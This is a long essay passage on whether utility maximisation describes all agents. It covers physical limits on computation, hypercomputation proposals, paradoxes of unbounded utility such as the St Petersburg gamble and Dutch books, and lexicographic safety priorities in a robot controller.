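This is over 10²¹ times the memory of all the world's computers in 2001, which Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* generously put at 10²¹ bits.

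*The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) explains that the simplest definitions of energy and entropy lead to violations of the bound, but that Horacio Casini found others that allow a rigorous proof of one form of it. According to *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023), Casini's form is about how well a measurement can tell one state from another. Treating the bound as a limit on a brain's memory therefore goes beyond what Casini proved, though it is common to do so.

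A deterministic brain with finitely many states would be a computable agent. But people can also write things down, much as a Turing machine writes on its tape, so it matters how much memory and time the universe could provide. Lloyd calculates an upper limit on past computation. Quantum mechanics allows a system with energy E at most 2E/πħ operations per second, so all the matter that could have affected us since the Big Bang could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations. That matter could hold about 10⁹⁰ bits, or 10¹²⁰ if gravity can also store information, but the larger figure is provisional because there is no complete quantum theory of gravity.

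Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, derive a limit on how many bits a civilisation could process in the future. Because the accelerating expansion of the universe carries distant matter out of reach, they estimate that a civilisation could bring at most 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules to one place. The acceleration also creates a horizon that gives off faint radiation at about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero, and keeping a computer colder than this would use up energy. At that temperature, they take the minimum energy needed to process a bit to be about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules. Dividing the available energy by this minimum gives a limit of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits.

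Their limit assumes that a cosmological constant, an unchanging energy of empty space, drives the acceleration. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) contrasts this with a universe that expands forever without one and can cool almost to absolute zero. Each bit would take less energy to process as such a universe cooled, so a finite store of energy might be enough for endless computation. The limit also assumes that processing every bit uses up energy, whereas Lloyd notes that flipping a bit requires energy but need not use it up. A computer that wasted no energy could run for longer, but if its memory were finite and its rules deterministic, it would eventually repeat itself.

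These limits make it unlikely that any agent has infinite machinery. They also show that calling an agent computable can mean very little. After 400 yes-or-no observations, an agent could have had any of about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ pasts. A table with an entry for each wouldn't fit into the universe, even by Lloyd's larger figure. The table exists only as a mathematical object, and being finite doesn't guarantee that a shorter program could replace it.

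### Watching an endless computation finish

A machine could solve the halting problem if it completed infinitely many steps in a finite time. Suppose its first step takes half a second, its second a quarter, its third an eighth, and so on. The machine runs a program and displays "never stops", changing this to "stops" if the program stops. After one second, the display is certain to be correct. Gandy's assumptions exclude this machine because its parts would have to send signals at ever greater speeds or over ever shorter distances.

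General relativity suggests a way to get the same effect with an ordinary computer, because clocks in different places can run at different rates. In a Malament-Hogarth spacetime, a computer can run forever by its own clock while an observer sees the entire run in a finite time. Mark Hogarth, a philosopher of physics, described in the 1990s how this could solve problems that no Turing machine can. In *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, Gábor Etesi and István Németi proposed using a rotating black hole. The observer falls in while the computer stays outside and sends a signal if the program stops. Any signal will arrive by the time the observer reaches a second horizon inside the black hole, so if none has arrived by then, the program never stops.

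Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, argue that quantum effects defeat this plan. Black holes slowly evaporate, so somebody would have to keep this one going by surrounding it with heat radiation, and the computer would sit in the same radiation. It would very rarely meet a particle energetic enough to destroy it, but over an endless run it almost certainly would. Their estimate of its lifetime is proportional to

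e^(Λ/T)

where Λ is the highest energy the computer can survive and T is the temperature in the same units. Doubling Λ squares this factor, but the lifetime remains finite. The observer may not survive either, because a proposed principle of quantum gravity implies that anyone who tries to cross the inner horizon burns up.

Borsten and Kim also find a general limit on how much an observer can speed up a computation through relativistic effects. In flat space, an observer who can withstand a temperature T for a time τ gets a speed-up of at most

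e^(πkTτ/ħ)

where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature the exponent is about 10¹⁴ for each second, so the limit is extremely generous. But a finite speed-up, however large, only makes ordinary programs finish sooner. To confirm that a program never stops by running it, the observer would need an infinite one.

Their case relies partly on unproven conjectures about quantum gravity. It also assumes that the observer and the computer are physical bodies, and doesn't cover an "observer" made of pure information and travelling at the speed of light. So it gives good reason to doubt that these machines can exist, but doesn't prove that they can't.

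### Weights with infinitely many digits

Hava Siegelmann, a computer scientist, studied neural networks whose connections have exact real numbers as weights. According to her laboratory's page, UMass' *Super-Turing Computation*, such a network can solve the halting problem. To see how this could work, let the weight w equal h, the gambler's uncomputable utility from earlier, in which the nth binary digit is 1 if program n halts and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose w begins 0.1011. Doubling it gives 1.011, so the first digit is 1 and program 1 halts. Removing the 1 and doubling the rest gives 0.11, so the second digit is 0 and program 2 never halts. The network can read as many digits as we like this way.

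Martin Davis, a logician who worked on the halting problem in the 1950s, thought the claim misleading. Davis (2002) explained in *Precision and Turing-computability* that these networks compute ordinary computable functions of their weights. In another message under the same title, he wrote that by "allowing arbitrary inputs, she gets arbitrary outputs". In the example, the network only reads out answers already in w. To set that weight, its builder would first have to solve the halting problem.

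One reply is that such weights might already exist in nature. *Real Numbers and Hypercomputation* (2006) points out that many physical theories describe quantities that can take any real value, and most real numbers are uncomputable. But if we found an uncomputable weight, we would have no reason to think that its digits encoded the answer to the halting problem or any other question we cared about.

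We also couldn't read many of the digits. If noise disturbs the weight by one part in a million, only about the first 20 binary digits are reliable, and a short table could replace them. Better equipment would reveal more digits, but Borsten and Kim argue that if the Bekenstein bound holds, a computer's size and energy limit how precisely it can measure a continuous quantity.

### Penrose's argument about mathematicians

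Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, argues that human mathematicians already exceed every program. He relies on Gödel's theorem, by which any consistent set of rules that a program can follow and that covers basic arithmetic has a true statement it can't prove. The statement in effect reads "these rules do not prove this statement". If some set of rules F captured everything a mathematician can establish, the mathematician could follow Gödel's reasoning, see that the statement for F is true, and so know something that F can't prove. Penrose concludes that no such F exists, and suggests that the brain uses an uncomputable physical process involving gravity and quantum mechanics.

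The main objection is that the mathematician may not be able to "see" that the statement is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that it is true if F is consistent, and F itself can prove that much. To conclude that the statement is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. But F would describe all of the mathematician's reasoning, including any hidden mistakes, and might be far too long to read. There is little reason to think that people can recognise such a set of rules as their own and also be sure that it never leads to a contradiction.

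According to *Martin Davis* (2025), Davis was convinced that human brains can't get round Gödel's theorem. But in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, he conceded that nobody knows whether brains do anything besides execute algorithms, though he thought the simplest hypothesis was that they don't. Even if Penrose is right that mathematicians can do things no algorithm can, they could still maximise expected utility, as the uncomputable agent AIXI does.

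### Undecidable questions about physical systems

Recent work has found many questions about physical systems that no program can answer in general. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports examples from collections of quantum particles and from swirling fluids, where even a being with perfect knowledge of the present couldn't fully predict the future. *Undecidability in Physics* (Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues, 2024) reviews such results. They don't necessarily show that the systems themselves do something uncomputable. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) makes an argument of this kind, and *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) responds to it.

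The reply is that a universe beyond simulation would have to solve an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) finds no evidence of such a process, and treats undecidability as a limit on what we can know rather than on what nature can do. For example, no general method can determine whether a laptop's programs will ever stop, but another computer can easily reproduce each step the laptop takes. Likewise, a fluid with an undecidable long-term future could follow rules that a program can apply moment by moment.

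### What a record of behaviour can show

Suppose someone claims that a sealed box solves the halting problem. We give it the first million programs, and every answer we can check is right. A program with a table of a million bits could have given the same answers. So could a smaller program that stores only how many of the million halt, which takes about 20 bits. It would run all the programs in parallel until that many had stopped, then conclude that the rest never will.

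The smaller program might take longer than the age of the universe, so we could exclude it by demanding quick answers. We could exclude the table by drawing test programs at random from a list too long for any table. But we can check an answer only if the test program stops while we are watching or we can prove that it never stops. A sufficiently fast program that used the same methods of proof could also pass these tests. As with the gambler's choices, no finite record can prove by itself that an agent is uncomputable.

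A record of a machine's behavior can't rule out that the machine exceeds any program, either. Ten years of normal thermostat readings are consistent with a device that, starting tomorrow, will switch the heating according to which programs halt. We dismiss this possibility because we know how thermostats work and because it is needlessly complicated.

The same difficulty affects ordinary machines. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) reports the argument that no finite test can generally verify that a device computes a given computable function correctly. People trust a pocket calculator with sums nobody has tried because they understand its circuits, and because the physics behind those circuits has passed many other tests. They could come to trust a hypercomputer in a similar way. Suppose a well-tested theory of gravity implied that our box has access to the whole of an endless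 computation, and the box kept giving quick answers that nobody could fault. We could then reasonably believe, though not with certainty, that the box does what no program can. An observer like AIXI, whose hypotheses are all programs, could never reach this conclusion.

Copeland has argued that experiments are needed to find out which functions physical machines can compute. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) summarises a reply by Konstantine Arkoudas, who calls this a category error because computation requires somebody to interpret a machine's states as symbols, and physics has no concept of interpretation. This objection matters less for Tyler's claim, which concerns only whether a program could turn the same observations into the same actions. We have to describe the actions, but we don't have to decide what they mean.

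*What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) suggests that the important question is whether anyone could ever confirm that a system exceeds a Turing machine. Even Davis, one of the strongest critics of hypercomputation, asked whether we can "really utterly exclude" a physical realisation of an uncomputable quantity. Tyler was right that there is no good evidence of a machine that solves the halting problem, but none of these arguments is enough to justify his prediction that there never will be.

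### An agent driven by quantum noise

An agent can be uncomputable without solving any problem, simply by acting at random. Suppose a device moves left when a quantum source clicks, which happens half the time, and right otherwise. If the source is truly random and the device runs forever, then with probability 1 no program produces its sequence of moves. The chance that a given program matches the first n moves is 2⁻ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the chance that it matches the whole sequence is zero. Programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the chance that at least one of them matches is no more than the sum of these zeros, which is zero.

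Whether this refutes the physical thesis is debated. It refutes any version that requires a program to reproduce exactly what a system does. But a program can easily calculate the probability of every finite series of moves, so it doesn't refute a version that is only about probabilities. According to Toby Ord's survey *Hypercomputation*, the logician Georg Kreisel likewise stated separate theses for mechanical and probabilistic systems.

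The noise does not let the device solve new problems. Suppose a machine that tosses quantum coins could determine whether any given program halts, with at least a two-thirds chance of being right for each program. An ordinary program could simulate the machine on longer and longer sequences of possible tosses, adding up the probability of each answer until one answer's total passed one half. That answer would have to be right, so the ordinary program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

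A real device makes only finitely many moves, and a table could list them afterwards, but the table would be about as long as the record of the moves. Fewer than one in a million of the possible series of 1,000 moves come from a program more than 20 bits shorter than the series.

So if quantum noise is truly random, Tyler's exception for uncomputable agents may cover devices that anyone could build, at least if we imagine them running forever. This depends on whether the noise source is part of the agent. If it is, no program can reproduce the agent's endless sequence of moves. If the source's clicks count as observations instead, the agent is like the one that looks at a die before moving, and a two-line program can reproduce its rule.

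## An agent that counts paperclips without limit

A machine that can do what no program can may be impossible to build, but someone could write a program whose utility is the number of paperclips it produces. Its expected utilities can still be infinite or undefined, because the count has no upper limit.

The St Petersburg gamble is the standard example. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays 2ⁿ paperclips if the first heads comes on toss n. The chance of this is 2⁻ⁿ, so every toss adds 1 to the expected number of paperclips:

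EU = 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum grows without limit. Suppose the payer owns only 2⁴⁰ paperclips, about a trillion, and hands over all of them if the prize should be larger. The first 40 tosses still add 1 each. The chance that heads comes later is 2⁻⁴⁰, and the prize is then 2⁴⁰, which adds 1 more. The gamble is therefore worth 41 paperclips, and doubling the payer's stock would raise the gamble's value only to 42.

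If every gamble has finitely many possible outcomes, an agent that ranks gambles by their expected number of paperclips obeys all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Allowing the uncapped St Petersburg gamble makes the agent violate continuity. The agent prefers the gamble to one paperclip, and one paperclip to none, so continuity requires some mixture of the gamble and nothing to be exactly as good as one paperclip. But any chance of playing, however small, has an infinite expectation, so every mixture that includes one is better than one paperclip. Whether this agent is a utility maximiser in the axiomatic sense therefore depends on which gambles we allow.

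### Short programs and vast payoffs

Nobody has enough paperclips to offer the uncapped gamble, so it may seem irrelevant to a real agent. But an agent's own beliefs can contain a gamble of the same kind. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved this for an agent that enters a number into an unknown environment and gets a number back. We can think of the agent's number as a choice of lever, and of the reply as a delivery of paperclips. The theorem assumes the following:

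- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far.
- These probabilities don't shrink too fast. Some program can calculate, for each hypothesis, a positive number that its probability never falls below.
- The utility function is unbounded, and its size is always at least that of some unbounded computable function. Every unbounded computable utility function qualifies.

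So the expected utility of any untried lever has no finite value. Under such beliefs, which include AIXI's universal prior, a computable utility function always gives finite expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

The proof finds hypotheses whose payoffs grow faster than their probabilities shrink:

1. Let B(x) be the largest number that any of the first x programs prints before halting. B overtakes every computable function infinitely often. If it didn't, a program could calculate a limit on B and then print a number above that limit.
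2. Turn each program into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis agrees with everything the agent has seen, but says that the next pull will deliver at least as many paperclips as the program prints.
3. By assumption, some program can calculate a minimum probability for the first x of these hypotheses. One divided by this minimum is a computable function of x, so B overtakes it infinitely often.
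4. Each time it does, some hypothesis has a payoff of at least one divided by its probability, and so adds at least 1 to the expected utility. Infinitely many terms of at least 1 have no finite sum.

Under the universal prior, ordinary arithmetic is enough to show the problem. Suppose a 200-bit program describes a world in which a certain lever delivers 9^(9^9) paperclips, a number with about 370 million digits. The program's weight is 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, and multiplying by this removes only about 60 digits. Adding another "^9" to the program might take 16 bits, which divides its weight by 65,536, but the new payoff has nearly 9^(9^9) digits. The function B is needed only for priors that penalise long programs much more heavily.

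The 2009 theorem extends this to agents that keep acting and observing. It assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, which de Blanc compares to caring about one's perception of one's family rather than the family. So it applies to an agent that values the reading on a paperclip counter, but not automatically to one that values paperclips. If the reading can't be negative, every policy has infinite expected utility, so running a paperclip factory ranks equally with melting it down. If the reading can also fall without limit, the expected utilities are undefined.

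Comparing two policies one world at a time cancels out the worlds in this proof, because they deliver their paperclips whatever the agent does. But other programs describe worlds that reward only the factory or only the meltdown. Their payoffs also grow faster than their probabilities shrink, so the differences between the policies have no definite sum either.

An uncomputable utility function can avoid this problem. De Blanc describes an agent whose utility is the length of the shortest program that reproduces everything it perceives. This length has no upper limit, and no program can calculate it in general. Yet if program number i has a weight of about 2⁻ⁱ, the expected utility of every computable policy is finite, because the length grows only about as fast as the logarithm of i. Tyler's claim makes exceptions for uncomputable agents, but here the computable utility function causes the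 problem.

### A lottery that is better than itself

One could blame the prior, but other results need no particular prior. Paul Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, showed that three conditions on preferences contradict each other:

- Antisymmetry: an agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- Unbounded utilities: there is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before.
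- Dominance: if we replace every prize in a lottery with something better, the whole lottery gets better, even if it has infinitely many prizes.

He doesn't assume that the agent has a utility function, or that its preferences are complete or transitive. For an agent that counts paperclips, we can use prizes of 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. The table shows a lottery with these prizes and a better replacement for each.

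| Prize | Chance | Replacement | Average of the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | coin toss between 0 and 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1/4 | coin toss between 0 and 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | coin toss between 0 and 9 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 1/16 | coin toss between 0 and 27 | 13.5 |

By dominance, the lottery with the replacements is better than the original. But it is also the same lottery. A prize of 1 now comes from winning the coin toss in the first row, which has a chance of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, as before. A prize of 3 has a chance of 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and so on down the table. The prize is 0 with the remaining chance of 1/2. The agent therefore prefers the lottery to itself, which violates antisymmetry.

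The contradiction is worse if losses are unbounded too, because it then needs only a weaker form of dominance. Under this form, a mixture of things better than nothing is itself better than nothing, and likewise for things worse than nothing. Suppose a lottery has a 1/2 chance of winning 1 paperclip, a 1/4 chance of losing 3, a 1/8 chance of winning 9, a 1/16 chance of losing 27, and so on. If we pair each win with the loss after it, every pair is bad on average, starting with 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4. The lottery is therefore worse than nothing. But if we set the first win aside and pair each loss with the win after it, every pair is good on average, starting with −3/4 + 9/8 = 3/8. Since the first win is good too, the lottery is also better than nothing.

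*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) shows how an agent with such preferences can lose money. Lin values every dollar equally and holds a St Petersburg ticket, A. A stranger offers her $100 and another St Petersburg ticket, B, in exchange for A. The tickets depend on different coins, so neither is better, and Lin spends $50 to go and make the trade. When she arrives, she learns that B has already paid out $16. Ticket A is worth more to her than any finite amount, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever B had paid.

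Lin could foresee this and stay at home. But suppose the stranger is on the way to tell her what A has yielded, and will then offer her B for $100. Lin knows that A will have yielded some finite amount, and that she will then want to buy B. Today she prefers keeping A to buying B for $100, so she would pay $50 to avoid the meeting, even though she could attend it, keep A and lose nothing.

Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, an agent that would prefer one option to another given each possible answer to some question should prefer that option before learning the answer, even if there are infinitely many possible answers. Lin prefers B given any result for A, and A given any result for B, so the principle would require her to prefer each ticket to the other.

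Savage's theory includes the same principle for questions with finitely many answers. Defenders of the finite principle argue that people who break it take foreseeable losses or pay to avoid information. Both happen in Lin's story, so Russell and Isaacs think the argument works equally well for infinitely many answers. Some philosophers reject the argument because they see a person's choices at different times as like the choices of different people, but that objection would also undermine the argument for the finite principle.

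### Good bets that add up to a loss

In *An airtight Dutch book* (1999), the philosopher Vann McGee showed how an agent with unbounded utilities can be led into a sure loss. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each of which an agent finds acceptable, that together must lose money. In the version in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003), someone offers the agent an endless series of bets on when a repeatedly tossed coin will first land tails. The table lists the first four bets, with amounts in dollars.

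| Bet | Tails on toss 1 (chance 1/2) | Toss 2 (1/4) | Toss 3 (1/8) | Toss 4 (1/16) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 2 | −4 | +9 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | −10 | +21 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −22 | +45 | 0.0625 |

Every bet has a positive expected value, so someone who values each dollar equally wants to take them all. But taking them all loses $1 for certain. If the first tails comes on toss 2, for example, bet 2 wins $9 and bet 3 loses $10. Whichever toss the first tails comes on, the bet with that number wins and the next bet loses $1 more. If tails never comes, which has probability 0, bet 1 loses $1.

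The conflict is between accepting every bet with a positive expected value and refusing any package of bets that is sure to lose. According to Neel Krishnaswami, a participant in a LessWrong discussion, McGee proved that one can build such a package against any agent with unbounded utilities and infinitely many possible states of the world. In *Trust in Bayes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, adds that utility need not rise in proportion to money, as long as it rises without limit, and that no outcome needs an infinite utility. If the agent values extra dollars less and less, the bets can grow faster. A bounded utility function blocks the argument, because the stakes in utility can't keep doubling.

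Yudkowsky's answer is to accept a very large but finite number of bets. The first ten together are worth about $2. They lose $1 in more than 99 per cent of tries and win $3,069 in about one in a thousand. Each further bet would make the package slightly better, but taking all of them is worse than taking none, so there is no best number to take.

Krishnaswami objected in the comments on *Trust in Bayes* that someone who answers this way no longer chooses by expected utility. Arntzenius and colleagues side with Yudkowsky when the agent decides on all the bets at once, because an agent can be right to want each bet without being right to want all of them. If the bets come one at a time and the agent can't commit itself in advance, they accept that a rational agent may take every bet and lose, and they attribute the loss to its inability to commit rather than to faulty reasoning.

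### Name any number

An agent can lack a best option even when its choice involves no bets or probabilities. Suppose it may name any whole number and will receive that many paperclips. Whatever number it names, it could have named a larger one. If it keeps adding digits forever, it gets nothing. An uncomputable agent would have no best option either, because every number it could name is also finite.

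Arntzenius and colleagues discuss a person whom God lets choose any finite lifespan. If the person's utility has an upper limit, "pick a large number" is useful advice, because a long enough life comes arbitrarily close to that limit. If every extra year adds the same utility, even a trillion years falls arbitrarily far short of other options. They suggest no longer asking which choice is rational and only ranking the choices, so that asking for two years is better than asking for one.

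An agent that names a trillion is still a utility maximiser in the behavioural sense, because Dewey's function gives naming a trillion the top score. But it doesn't maximise the number of paperclips, and no other agent could. Bounding the utility function wouldn't guarantee a best option either, since the button is worth 10 − 1/t, which is bounded but has no maximum.

### What the remedies cost

De Blanc suggests that the simplest remedy is a bounded utility function. Suppose N paperclips have utility N/(N + 1,000,000). A million are worth 0.5, 99 million are worth 0.99, and no number is worth 1. This agent always wants more paperclips, but it prefers a guaranteed 99 million to a 98 per cent chance of any number, however large. Yudkowsky calls a trade of this kind "simply stupid". He says that if a person's values are unbounded, replacing them with bounded ones means acting on the wrong morality.

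The bounded function describes a different agent, because it leads to different choices between gambles. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine a Methuselah who would give up a dollar for any chance of living longer, however small, if the extra life were long enough. His preferences seem coherent, yet no bounded utility function represents them. But many people find it absurd to give up a lot for a tiny chance of a huge reward. Russell and Isaacs distrust that reaction, and cite an experiment in which people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than 2,000.

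Physics might limit the outcomes instead. Krauss and Starkman's estimate of the energy a civilisation could collect would be enough to make about 4 × 10⁵³ one-gram paperclips. The St Petersburg gamble would then be worth only about 179 paperclips. But the agent would have to be completely certain of the limit. If it assigns even a one-in-a-billion chance to there being no limit, the gamble's expected value is infinite again.

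Ignoring tiny probabilities would avoid this, but it makes preferences depend on how many steps a gamble has. Suppose an agent ignores any chance below one in a thousand. It prefers a 1 in 600 chance of a million paperclips to ten for certain. Now suppose a coin toss first decides whether it gets anything. The chance of a million falls to 1 in 1,200, which the agent ignores, so it prefers the 1 in 2 chance of ten. Adding the same coin toss to both options has reversed its preference, which violates the independence axiom. Christiano finds ignoring tiny probabilities much less appealing than bounding the utilities.

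An agent could also give up dominance. For example, it could treat all options with infinite expectation as equally good or as impossible to compare. It would then see no benefit in receiving an extra dollar in every possible world, or in doubling the probability of all the good ones. The LessWrong post *Utility need not be bounded* describes a revision of Savage's axioms that allows unbounded utilities together with the better-behaved infinite games.

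Restricting the axioms to gambles with finitely many outcomes would also remove the contradictions, but Christiano doubts that this is in the spirit of unbounded utilities. Even if each decision a person might face has finitely many outcomes, there might be infinitely many such decisions. The person's parents would then have faced infinitely many outcomes when they decided how to raise their child.

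A more promising option is to keep the unbounded utilities and make vast payoffs unlikely enough. A gamble that yields 2ⁿ paperclips with probability 3/4ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3, and so on, has infinitely many prizes but an expected value of exactly 3 paperclips. One commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that the argument does not rule out a "leverage penalty", which makes a hypothesis less likely the more utility is at stake, though he wasn't sure that such penalties are a good idea. De Blanc's theorem does not apply if the penalty is strong enough, because no program can calculate in advance how large a payoff an arbitrary program will print, or whether it will print one.

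Christiano accepts that a single decision is unlikely to affect a vast number of people, but thinks the penalty makes no sense when applied to the value of whole universes. If a universe can contain that many people, they could all be in ordinary situations, making similar decisions. The total at stake would be just as large without anyone being in an unusually powerful position.

Someone designing an agent can avoid most of these problems by choosing a bounded utility function. This helps people less if their values are already unbounded. Christiano advised anyone committed to unbounded gains and losses to stop basing decisions on probabilities, though he later became more sympathetic to giving up dominance.

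### An agent with finitely many hypotheses

Defenders of the utility model could reply that a finite agent never adds up an infinite sum. Its memory can hold only finitely many hypotheses, and if each predicts a finite number of paperclips, every option has a finite expected utility. The paperclip counter would then be a utility maximiser in the axiomatic sense as well, at least for the gambles it can consider.

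Yet an agent with finite memory can still have infinitely many beliefs, because a short rule can specify them. The St Petersburg gamble takes one sentence to describe, and a short rule can assign a weight to every program. So an agent that fits on a laptop can accept a rule that implies infinite expected utilities, even though it will only ever calculate part of the sum. The agent breaks the axioms if we credit it with the preferences that the rule implies, but it may not if we credit it only with the results it has calculated.

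Even with a finite list of hypotheses, the one with the largest payoff can determine what the agent does. Suppose one lever makes a million paperclips for certain, and the agent gives a 2⁻²⁰⁰ chance to the hypothesis that a second lever makes 9^(9^9). It pulls the second lever, since no other hypothesis on an ordinary list has a payoff close to that size. If we add a 216-bit hypothesis that a third lever makes 9^(9^(9^9)), the agent switches to the third lever.

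Christiano is less worried about payoffs that are huge but bounded. He thinks a reasonable bet for an agent that takes them seriously is to keep its options open, work out what is going on and stay sane, so it should behave fairly normally. That seems plausible if the agent can learn which of the huge payoffs is real before it has to choose. If it has to choose sooner, two copies of the paperclip counter could pull different levers just because one can consider slightly longer hypotheses.

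## An agent that puts one goal infinitely above another

Suppose a program controls a warehouse robot. For each action the robot could take, the program receives the probability of an injury, H, and the expected reward for the task, R, which lies between 0 and 1. It picks the action with the lowest H and uses R only to break ties. Like the person who considers money only to break ties between chances of survival, the program violates the continuity axiom.

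Three outcomes are enough to show this. A is safe with a reward of 1, B is safe with a reward of 0, and C is an injury with a reward of 0. The program prefers A to B and B to C, so continuity requires some mixture of A and C to be exactly as good as B. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a break-even point. The program has no such point, because it prefers A for certain to B, but prefers B to a mixture with even a one-in-a-trillion chance of C.

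The program satisfies the other three axioms. It can compare any two options, and it ranks them as a dictionary orders two-letter words, so its preferences never form a cycle. Economists call such preferences lexicographic. Independence holds because mixing the same third gamble into two options shrinks the differences between them in H and R by the same factor, so neither difference changes sign. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, prove that any agent with an "infinitely bad" outcome of this kind violates continuity, as long as it isn't indifferent between all safe outcomes.

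Like the fruit trader, the program is therefore a utility maximiser in the behavioural sense but not in the axiomatic one. Suppose we try to describe its preferences with ordinary utilities of 1 for A, 0 for B and −M for C. A mixture with a chance ε of injury then has an expected utility of

1 − ε(1 + M)

which is above 0 whenever ε is less than 1/(1 + M). If M is a million, the agent we have described accepts a one-in-two-million chance of injury in exchange for the reward, which the program would never do.

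### An ordering that no numbers can represent

Even if we stop asking for averages, a function that gives better options higher numbers may not exist, as the economist Gerard Debreu showed in 1954. His example ranks the points of a plane by their first coordinate and uses the second only to break ties. The same problem arises for the robot if H can be any real number from 0 to 1 and R can be either 0 or 1. Suppose some function U gave every such option a number in the right order.

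1. For each H, the option with reward 1 is better than the one with reward 0, so there is a gap between their two values of U.
2. The gaps for different levels of H can't overlap, because every option with a lower H beats every option with a higher one.
3. Each gap contains a fraction, and since the gaps don't overlap, these fractions are all different.
4. There would therefore be as many fractions as real numbers between 0 and 1. But we can list all the fractions, and no list contains all the real numbers, so U can't exist.

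Dewey's function avoids this problem because it only has to rank the chosen action first and doesn't have to rank the others correctly.

Debreu's example needs uncountably many options. If we can put the options in a list, even an endless one, a simple formula gives each of them a number:

U(x) = the sum of 1/2ⁿ over every n for which option n is worse than x

If x is better than y, everything worse than y is also worse than x. So x's total includes everything in y's total plus an amount for y itself, which gives x the higher number. Options that tie get equal numbers. This works for any complete and transitive preferences over a list of options.

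The robot's program needs a list of this kind to work. If it received H only as a series of approximations, it could never confirm a tie, as with the gambler's preferences, so it would never compare rewards. If H and R are exact fractions, the program can settle every comparison, the options form a list, and U is computable. But U only ranks the options. Averaging the numbers it gives to A, B and C still can't predict choices between gambles, because the one-in-two-million argument used only fractions and so applies here too.

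### What finite precision can hide

A defender of the utility model could reply that no real machine handles arbitrarily small probabilities. Suppose every probability the robot receives is a multiple of 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1024. We can then replace the program with one that maximises

R − 1025 × H

This is an ordinary expected utility, in which an outcome's utility is its reward, minus 1025 if there is an injury. The smallest possible difference in H changes expected utility by 1025/1024, slightly more than the largest possible difference in reward. The weighted program therefore always picks the safer action, and picks the higher reward when the risks are equal, as the original does.

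The table shows how the two programs respond to an action that adds some risk and some reward to a safe alternative worth 0.

| Added risk | Added reward | Original program | Change in weighted score | Weighted program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | accepts | +0.001 | accepts |
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 1 | refuses | −0.001 | refuses |
| 2⁻¹¹ | 1 | refuses | +0.4995 | accepts |

The last row can't arise while probabilities are multiples of 2⁻¹⁰. It can arise if someone fits a sensor with one more bit of precision, and the two programs then behave differently.

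The reply is therefore correct for any fixed, finite list of options, because some finite weight will always reproduce the agent's choices. But the 1025 comes from the resolution of the robot's probabilities, not from how bad an injury is. Weights of 5,000 or a million would fit the same choices just as well, but the robot would start taking risks at a different point under each one. With a weight of 1025, it would accept a one-in-a-million chance of injury for a reward of little more than 0.001. As with the button, only the agent's code, and no finite set of tests, can show that its priority is infinite rather than very large.

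The weight also has to grow quickly as the robot plans further ahead. If the probabilities at each step are multiples of 2⁻¹⁰, the total risks of two ten-step plans can differ by as little as 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The weight has to be more than 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, even if the total reward still can't exceed 1. If plans can be any length, no finite weight is enough. Large weights also cause rounding problems. Standard computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding a reward of 1 to a penalty of 10²⁰ leaves the penalty unchanged, and the program can no longer use reward to choose between equally risky plans. Storing the risk and the reward as two separate numbers avoids this.

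The LessWrong post *VNM expected utility theory* defends the model differently. It proposes that a utility function should cover only the preferences in a given context that are comparable in strength to the strongest ones there. When the robot's options differ in risk, its utility would be −H, and "indifference" would mean only that it doesn't care enough about the reward to give up any safety. When all the options are equally safe, its utility would be R. This describes the robot well, but two utility functions and a rule for switching between them amount to the original program.

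### Why writing "infinity" doesn't work

It may seem simpler to give an injury a utility of minus infinity. The trouble with this is clearest in Pascal's wager, the 17th-century argument that a rational person should believe in God. If God exists, believers gain infinite happiness, and everything else at stake is finite. However small the probability p that God exists, as long as it isn't zero, believing has an expected utility of

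p × ∞ + (1 − p) × (something finite) = ∞

while not believing has a finite one.

*Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek, 2003) argues that the conclusion doesn't follow even if we accept all of this. Someone could toss a coin and believe only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so this plan has the same expected utility as simply believing. The same is true of believing only if a die lands on six. Even someone who ignores the question has some chance of ending up a believer, so ignoring it has infinite expected utility too. Every action is then equally good, and the theory gives no reason to choose one over another.

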